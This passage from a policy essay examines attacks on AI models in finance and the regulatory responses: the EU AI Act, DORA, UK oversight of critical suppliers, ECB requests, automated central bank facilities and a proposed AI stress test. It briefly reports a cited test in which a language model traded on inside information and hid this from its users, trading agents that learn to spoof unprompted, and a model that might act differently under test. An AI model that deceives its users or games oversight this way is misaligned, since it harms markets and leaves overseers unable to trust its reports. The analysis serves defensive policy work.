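Spectre, a design flaw in most modern processors, is a closer precedent. Researchers told chip makers about it in mid-2017, and the public learned of it in January 2018. The companies could not fully repair existing chips, but they used those months to prepare software changes that reduced the danger but slowed some computers. Researchers who discover an attack on trading models could similarly warn regulators, exchanges and large trading firms first. Those firms could test the attack on their private models, which outsiders can't do. But somebody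 might leak the details, and large firms could protect themselves before smaller ones knew of the danger.

Hofweber and colleagues were probably right to publish a general warning. The case for publishing working code or naming vulnerable shares would be much weaker. Other researchers can't check the claim without those details, but a successful test would give better information to attackers as well as defenders.

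### Unequal access to defensive AI

Restricting access to AI that can find software flaws creates a similar conflict. Adrian and colleagues warn that the best defensive tools may remain concentrated in a few countries and institutions. Banks in poorer countries use much of the same software as banks in rich ones, but they often have fewer security staff and may install patches later. They also rely more on small suppliers of specialised financial software, who can be slow to fix it, though it is harder for AI to attack.

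Developers have good reason to restrict access to a model, because every additional user might misuse it or let somebody steal it. They can still share some of the benefits by using the model to help repair widely used software. But these repairs do little for a payment program that only three banks use, unless somebody runs the model on that program too. Adrian and colleagues recommend prioritising such specialised software when computing power is scarce, especially the programs behind poorer countries' financial market infrastructure.

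Rich countries would benefit from helping, because banks everywhere connect to the same payment networks. In 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank, sent false payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and stole $81 million. The theft shows that attackers can get into international payments through a weakly protected bank, though most of the loss fell on Bangladesh.

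### Losses for people who chose none of the systems

An investor who connects an agent to a brokerage account has at least accepted the broker's terms, but a worker saving for a pension has not chosen her fund's forecasting models. The people whose wages or pensions arrived late during the TARGET outage had not chosen the settlement system either. Kashyap and Wetherilt note that after an attack, managers may withdraw a service instead of keeping part of it running by hand. This may be cheaper for the firm, but it can leave customers without money they need that day.

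Still, nobody could run a payment system if every user had to approve its technology, and users benefit when AI catches fraud or lowers costs. A more practical question is whether they will receive compensation and can make essential payments in the meantime. Compensation based on interest alone would ignore most of the harm. At an interest rate of 5%, a €1,000 payment that arrives a day late costs the recipient about 14 cents in interest, but the delay may also cause them to miss a rent payment.

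### Human control at machine speed

Nobody could meaningfully approve each decision of a program that makes one every millisecond. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a simple signal and much longer to judge a trade. The program would make 200 decisions before anyone could press a button, and 30,000 in the half-minute it might take to read an explanation.

Trading agents built on language models are slower, so a person could approve their orders, but that person might approve them without much thought. Cecchetti and colleagues cite research in which people followed advice they knew came from an AI, even when it conflicted with other information they had and with their own interests.

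*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes placing automated controls beside each model to enforce limits within milliseconds. Regulators would run programs that look for dangerous patterns across firms, independent auditors would add further checks, and people would still approve decisions in high-risk settings. The automated controls would be fast enough, but an attacker could try to deceive them as well as the models. The paper therefore recommends a mixture of controls, from fixed rules to AI agents, so that one attack is less likely to defeat them all.

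Another option is to slow some decisions down. A pension fund could usually wait ten minutes for someone to review a large sale. But a market maker that could not change its prices for even ten seconds would lose money to faster traders. It might stop offering to buy, which would make any fall in prices worse.

People have to control the fastest systems mostly in advance, by setting limits, testing them and deciding when a program must stop. This control can be real if the person in charge understands the system well enough to set sensible limits and has the authority to refuse to run it. Otherwise, that person is mainly there to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

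## Rules and supervision

The EU, the UK and the US have no law aimed specifically at attacks that could spread from AI models to the whole financial system. They rely on voluntary guidance and on laws about AI products, banks' technology and trading. Each addresses only some of the five conditions for a systemic attack: (1) the attacker changes a model's output, (2) nobody checks the output before it becomes an action, (3) many firms act the same way, (4) their actions are large enough to move a market or stop a service, and (5) efforts to contain the damage fail.

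### Making models harder to attack

The EU's 2024 AI Act comes closest to regulating attacks on models directly. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure for as long as they are in use. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Developers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs return as new training data.

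Article 15 therefore addresses condition 1, but it sets no minimum level of protection. A developer whose defence cuts an attack's success rate from 90% to 70% can't tell from the text whether that is enough. Technical standards should eventually help. The word "unauthorised" also makes it unclear whether the article covers attacks carried out through the market, since a trader who misleads a model with real orders may have the right to place them.

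The bigger limitation is the list of high-risk uses, which includes few of the models that could cause a crash:

| Use | Does the AI Act list it as high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Credit scores for individuals | Yes |
| Pricing life and health insurance for individuals | Yes |
| Credit decisions about companies | No |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the Act explicitly excludes it |
| Trading and market forecasts | No |
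| Safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure such as data centres | Yes |
| Forecasting electricity demand to plan which plants run | Probably not, unless the forecast works as a safety component |

The duties for high-risk systems have not started yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in the table, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards were late. A credit model that a bank already uses when the duties start will be exempt from most of them until somebody changes its design significantly.

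Cecchetti and colleagues point out that the AI Act focuses on protecting individuals and is therefore insufficient against most sources of systemic risk. This focus explains why the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not market forecasting. A wrong credit score harms an identifiable person, whereas a wrong market forecast harms the firm that relied on it and perhaps, through its effect on prices, everyone else.

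Another part of the Act partly fills the gap. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attacks and protect them from theft. These duties cover the models behind many trading agents, but not how a broker or investor connects an agent to an account.

The UK has no equivalent law, and the FCA is not asking for new powers over AI, according to Legal 500. The FCA expects firms to stress-test their AI systems and holds senior managers personally responsible for them under its existing rules. In September 2026 the FCA and the Bank of England published detailed observations on using advanced AI for cyber defence, but Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* notes that these introduced no new rules or expectations.

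In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that set the pattern for how US banks check their models. The regulators asked banks to have people who did not build a model test it, and to see how small changes to the inputs affect the results. The second check is similar to a test for evasion but is not sufficient, because a model can tolerate small random changes and still fail badly against changes that an attacker has chosen.

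The US Treasury has addressed attacks on models more directly. Its March 2024 report on AI-specific cybersecurity risks in finance covered poisoning, evasion, model extraction and leaks of training data. In February 2026 it published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in the sector, and neither document is binding. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) cites unnamed people who say American bank supervisors have also begun asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, whether they can audit the agents' decisions and how they would shut them down. The regulators declined to comment. These questions mainly concern condition 2, because an agent that can't exceed its limits does less harm when somebody deceives it.

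### What the ECB asked banks to do by 31 October

The most specific official request of 2026 concerned attacks carried out with AI. On 7 July the ECB wrote to the 110 banks it supervises directly, as Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reports, and asked each for an action plan by 31 October. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* by Buch (2026), who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wants banks first to:

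- protect the systems that outsiders can reach over the internet, including software from suppliers;
- repair flaws faster and prepare for many more patches;
- improve monitoring, with AI tools where these are safe to use;
- check whether their suppliers can keep up.

Over the longer term, banks should replace outdated technology, divide their networks so that an intruder can't move freely, and practise recovering from fast attacks. The ECB will compare the plans and tell banks what it learns. The letter is a supervisory request, but it draws on binding requirements. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* explains that the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires boards to approve a framework for managing technology risk.

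These measures would make it harder to break into a data feed or alter a stored model, so they help with condition 1. They would do little against a false news story or a misleading order, because neither requires a break-in. The letter doesn't ask banks to test whether an attacker could deceive their own models.

Supervision also takes up the time of specialists who are needed for repairs. The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to free up their time. AFME, which represents banks and other firms in European financial markets, wanted the ECB to cancel the questionnaire and delay inspections and some penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break into a firm's systems. That would free more people to fix known weaknesses, but firms would have fewer opportunities to find others.

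The ESRB made a broader request in a warning published the same day. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026), operators of important payment and settlement systems should review and update their cybersecurity, and their supervisors should make sure that the systems are adequately protected. The warning does not oblige its recipients to act or explain why they have not, as a formal ESRB recommendation would. The ESRB said it would reassess the danger every quarter.

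### Limiting dependence on one supplier

DORA addresses common exposure, and therefore condition 3, in two ways. Before signing an important technology contract, a financial firm must consider whether it depends too much on one supplier, and it needs a plan for leaving the supplier. The EU's three financial regulators also oversee suppliers they designate as critical. They designated 19 in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

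This oversight extends beyond cloud computing, although Cecchetti and colleagues describe it as limited to that. DORA defines technology services to include digital and data services generally, and the list contains data and telecoms companies as well as cloud providers. The more important gap is that none of the 19 mainly develops AI models.

The overseers can demand information, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with their requests faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with €100 billion of annual turnover, that is about

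€100 billion / 365 × 1% = €2.7 million a day

or roughly €500 million in total. The penalty does not apply to a supplier that cooperates but rejects a recommendation. In that case the overseers can publicise the refusal, and national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend the service. If hundreds of firms rely on the supplier, using that power could cause the very disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

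The UK's critical third parties regime, created by a 2023 law, resembles DORA's oversight. The Treasury chooses which suppliers the regime covers. It designated the relevant Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle companies from 13 July 2026, and BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, as Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. The nine must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. Regulators can also make and enforce rules for them, but only for services the financial system depends on.

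BlackRock's designation is the most relevant to the problem of shared models, because other institutions use its Aladdin platform to manage investments and measure risk. An error in those measurements could affect many investors at once. However, a supplier can report an incident only after noticing it, and a platform that gives slightly wrong risk figures may stay online and pass every availability test.

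None of the nine is mainly an AI developer either. The House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the government in January to designate critical AI and cloud providers. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the committee welcomed the first four designations but said that specific AI firms might have to follow. The case for waiting is that few firms yet let language models act alone, so a failure at a model developer would mostly inconvenience staff. But if agents quickly gain more freedom, a regime that designates suppliers only after finance depends on them will always act too late.

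A 1962 law allows American bank regulators to examine some of the companies that provide services to banks. The regulators have no public list of critical technology suppliers comparable to the EU and UK lists.

Designation makes a supplier safer but does not reduce firms' dependence on it. Neither DORA nor the British regime limits how many banks may use the same cloud service or model. Banks might treat designation as an endorsement and move to designated companies, although both regimes leave each bank responsible for its own suppliers. Several companies are designated under both regimes and could face conflicting demands. British and EU regulators signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026 to reduce that problem, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

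### Containing the damage

The oldest binding rules address conditions 2 and 4, because they limit what a trading program can do, whatever misled it. The SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and to block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, which paid $12 million in 2013 over the faulty software that had nearly destroyed it. The EU's financial market rules, MiFID II, similarly require firms to test their trading algorithms, set limits on orders and be able to cancel all orders at once.

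These rules would stop the implausible orders that some deceived agents placed in experiments. But each limit applies to one firm. If 50 firms may each sell up to $100 million of shares, a shared error could make them sell

50 × $100 million = $5 billion

without breaking a single limit. That is more than the $4.1 billion sale that preceded the flash crash.

Laws against market manipulation work by deterrence, and EU law also requires exchanges and trading firms to look for and report suspicious orders. These laws can make an attack riskier for someone who wants to profit and later spend the money, but they have less effect on a hostile state. Cecchetti and colleagues say the rules also depend on a person knowing what they are doing, and cite a test in which a language model traded on inside information and then hid this from its users. They think lawmakers may need to amend the rules on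 insider dealing and market abuse.

The same report proposes several changes to the tools that regulators already have:

- Banks could hold more capital against technology failures and more cash against sudden withdrawals. A supervisor could also demand extra capital from a bank that uses AI carelessly.
- Circuit breakers could cover more markets and act more often.
- AI providers could have to put their own money at risk, as many hedge fund managers do, and firms would have to show that they understand the AI they use.
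- Funds and insurers could have to label products that rely on AI.

Of the proposals from the ESRB's scientific advisers, requiring banks to hold extra capital is the most promising against attacks, because it gives them a reason to protect their models before anything goes wrong. Extra capital can absorb a loss, but it can't restart a payment system. Labels would tell customers that a fund uses AI but wouldn't help them judge whether anyone could deceive it. The ESRB has not turned these proposals into formal recommendations.

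Central banks provide support of last resort in a crisis, and their officials usually take hours or days to decide who receives it. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that this would be too slow if AI investors can start a run within minutes. They propose facilities that lend or buy assets automatically when the market meets conditions set in advance.

Such a facility could work without being used. In their model of a run, investors stay only if the chance of avoiding a crisis is at least c/b, the cost of staying divided by its reward. Suppose a facility would stop a share q of the crises that would otherwise happen. A simple extension of the model gives a new tipping point:

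θ* = (c/b − q) / (1 − q)

If c/b is 0.4 and there is no facility, investors run when the system's resilience is below 0.4. A facility that would stop a quarter of crises lowers the tipping point to (0.4 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2. A system with a resilience of 0.3 is then safe without any central bank lending, because investors who expect help have less reason to leave. The figures are invented, and the calculation omits the main drawback of such a promise, which is that investors who expect a rescue may borrow more and take greater risks.

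### Helping authorities see an attack

Authorities can't contain an attack on several firms if they mistake it for unrelated faults. DORA requires financial firms to report a major technology incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Legal 500 reports that the UK's FCA has confirmed it will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses. Reports of near-misses are especially valuable because an attacker may test a method on one firm before using it on many. But a short deadline doesn't help if a firm fails to recognise an attack.

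Much of the IMF's advice is also about seeing trouble early and preparing for it. Adrian and colleagues recommend seven actions to national authorities, none of them binding:

| Action | What it involves | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Update surveillance | Include AI-enabled attacks and shared dependencies when monitoring financial stability | See |
| Oversee AI suppliers | Assess how concentrated they are and whether firms could replace them | Limit dependence |
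| Coordinate across sectors | Plan jointly with energy, telecoms and cloud companies | Contain |
| Expand simulations | Test technical failures together with their effects on funding and markets | Contain |
| Improve disclosure | Collect prompt, standardised reports of cyber incidents | See |
| Cooperate internationally | Make safety tests of AI models stronger and easier to compare | Make attacks harder |
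| Build monitoring capacity | Give supervisors and firms enough money, staff and skills | See |

Most of the fifth action, "AI-Specific Disclosure and Transparency Standards", concerns ordinary cyber incident reports. These could easily cover a stolen password, but reporting that a model had made 3,000 wrong decisions on genuine-looking data would require different questions, such as which version of the model was running and which inputs had changed. The fourth action would add most to what authorities already do, because it combines two kinds of test that they usually run separately.

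Cecchetti and colleagues want supervisors to build their own AI systems. They argue that supervisors using conventional tools would miss new risks, and that those using commercial AI would depend too much on the industry's assurances. EU authorities could share the cost, since few could match a large bank's salaries and computing power alone.

Danielsson and Uthemann go further and propose direct links between the authorities' AI and the systems of private firms. For example, an authority could ask each firm's AI how it would react to a sudden rise in interest rates, then combine the answers and look for a point at which everyone would sell. This is the only proposal here that would measure condition 3 directly. It could show that models from different suppliers act alike, which can't be learned from a list of suppliers. But a firm's AI might respond differently in a test than it would with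 real money at stake, and the combined result would still leave out investors who aren't connected.

*The Agentic Regulator* proposes a system at each firm that would collect data from the firm's models, enforce its policy, and link the automated controls beside each model to the regulators' own agents. In the paper's example, trading agents learn to spoof without being instructed to. The controls beside those agents would isolate them, while the firm's system and the regulators' agents looked for the same behaviour elsewhere. The framework could in principle address all five conditions together. Nobody has shown that it works across competing firms in a live market, and it would require them to share data that they now keep secret.

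### When the public response becomes a target

Automated public systems would almost certainly attract attackers, because a single system could affect every firm connected to it. An attacker might want to set off a response, block it, or profit from knowing when it will happen.

Suppose a central bank promises to buy a government bond whenever its price falls to €95, and that its purchases normally lift the price to €97. A trader buys ten million of the bonds at €95.50, then spreads a false story that pushes the price down the last 50 cents. When the central bank steps in, the trader sells and gains

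10 million × (€97 − €95.50) = €15 million

before costs. The trader has deceived other investors but has not touched the central bank's computers, so better cybersecurity would not prevent the scheme.

If a facility used a model to value collateral, an attacker could manipulate the model into overvaluing it. If the model valued a €60 million security at €100 million and the facility lent 90% of that amount, the central bank would lose €30 million if the borrower defaulted. An attacker could also try to convince investors that the facility would not open. In the calculation above, that belief alone would move the tipping point from 0.2 back to 0.4, even if the facility was working.

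If regulators' agents had the power to isolate trading programs, an attacker could make normal trading look suspicious and get many firms disconnected at once. Buyers would then disappear just when they were needed. The links that Danielsson and Uthemann propose could help supervisors prevent a crash by showing which signals make each firm sell, but an attacker could use the same information to cause one if it leaked.

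Automation can still be justified despite these dangers, because an official who needs six hours to approve a loan can't stop a run that lasts 20 minutes. But the dangers are a reason to keep automatic steps small and reversible. A facility could lend a limited amount for one day at an unattractive interest rate, after checking prices from several independent sources, and leave larger decisions to officials. A supervisor's link could collect answers without being able to send commands. These safeguards have drawbacks, since a cap on lending makes the promise to lend less convincing and every extra check takes time. The case for automated monitoring is stronger than the case for automated rescue, because a false alarm that only summons an official does much less harm than one that moves billions.

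### A stress test with a wrong model

British authorities have gone furthest towards testing some of these risks. The Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests in January 2026, and in October the Bank of England was considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank confirmed in November that its 2027 operational resilience stress test would include advanced AI. The test will examine how institutions respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption, and a related exercise will examine how authorities coordinate during simultaneous incidents. As described, the test covers attacks that use AI, not attacks on AI systems.

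A test of the other danger could start with ten banks that each lend €10 billion overnight to investment funds. Six of them rent the same model to judge how risky the funds are. Share prices have fallen all week and the funds need cash. That morning, a corrupted update makes the model rate sound funds as dangerous, and the six banks' limits automatically cut their lending by a quarter. Whether this matters depends on how much the other four banks can add:

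| | Calm market | Strained market |
|---|---|---|
| Lending withdrawn by the six banks | €15 billion | €15 billion |
| Extra lending by the other four | €12 billion | €4 billion |
| Funds' remaining shortfall | €3 billion | €11 billion |

The numbers are invented, but they show why the test should simulate a bad week. If the six banks noticed the error after making half of the cuts, the shortfall in the strained market would fall from €11 billion to €3.5 billion, so how quickly the banks detect the error matters as much as its size.

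The organisers would feed the wrong ratings into test copies of the banks' systems, without warning the staff who are supposed to catch them. They would then calculate how the lending cuts affected the funds, how many shares the funds had to sell and how far prices fell, and send the new prices back to the banks for another round. For comparison, they would run the same week with a correct model and with one that was visibly offline. The test would measure:

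- how long each bank took to notice, and whether its own checks, a customer or the supplier raised the alarm;
- how many decisions took effect before anyone reviewed them;
- how similar the banks' reactions were, including those of banks that didn't use the model;
- how much lending disappeared, and how much of it others could replace;
- how quickly each bank switched to another method, and whether that method relied on the same supplier or data;
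- when the authorities realised that six separate problems had one cause.

Such a test would assume condition 1 and examine the other four. It could not estimate how likely an attack is.

Existing exercises cover parts of this risk. DORA requires some firms to undergo penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers and try to break in. In its 2024 stress test, the ECB asked 109 banks how they would recover from an attack that damaged the databases of their main systems. Both exercises focus on intruders or visible failures, not on a model that keeps running but gives wrong answers. Ordinary financial stress tests include falling prices and failing borrowers, but they generally assume that banks' models and computers work as intended.

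The main practical obstacle would be getting the supplier to help prepare a convincing error. DORA allows several firms to join in a penetration test of a shared supplier, and British regulators can require resilience tests of the nine companies under their regime. An AI developer outside these regimes would have to volunteer or agree to testing in its contracts with banks. The results would also be sensitive, because they would show which model was worth attacking and how long an attack could go unnoticed. Authorities could publish the typical detection time and the most effective checks without naming the supplier or the bank slowest to detect the error.
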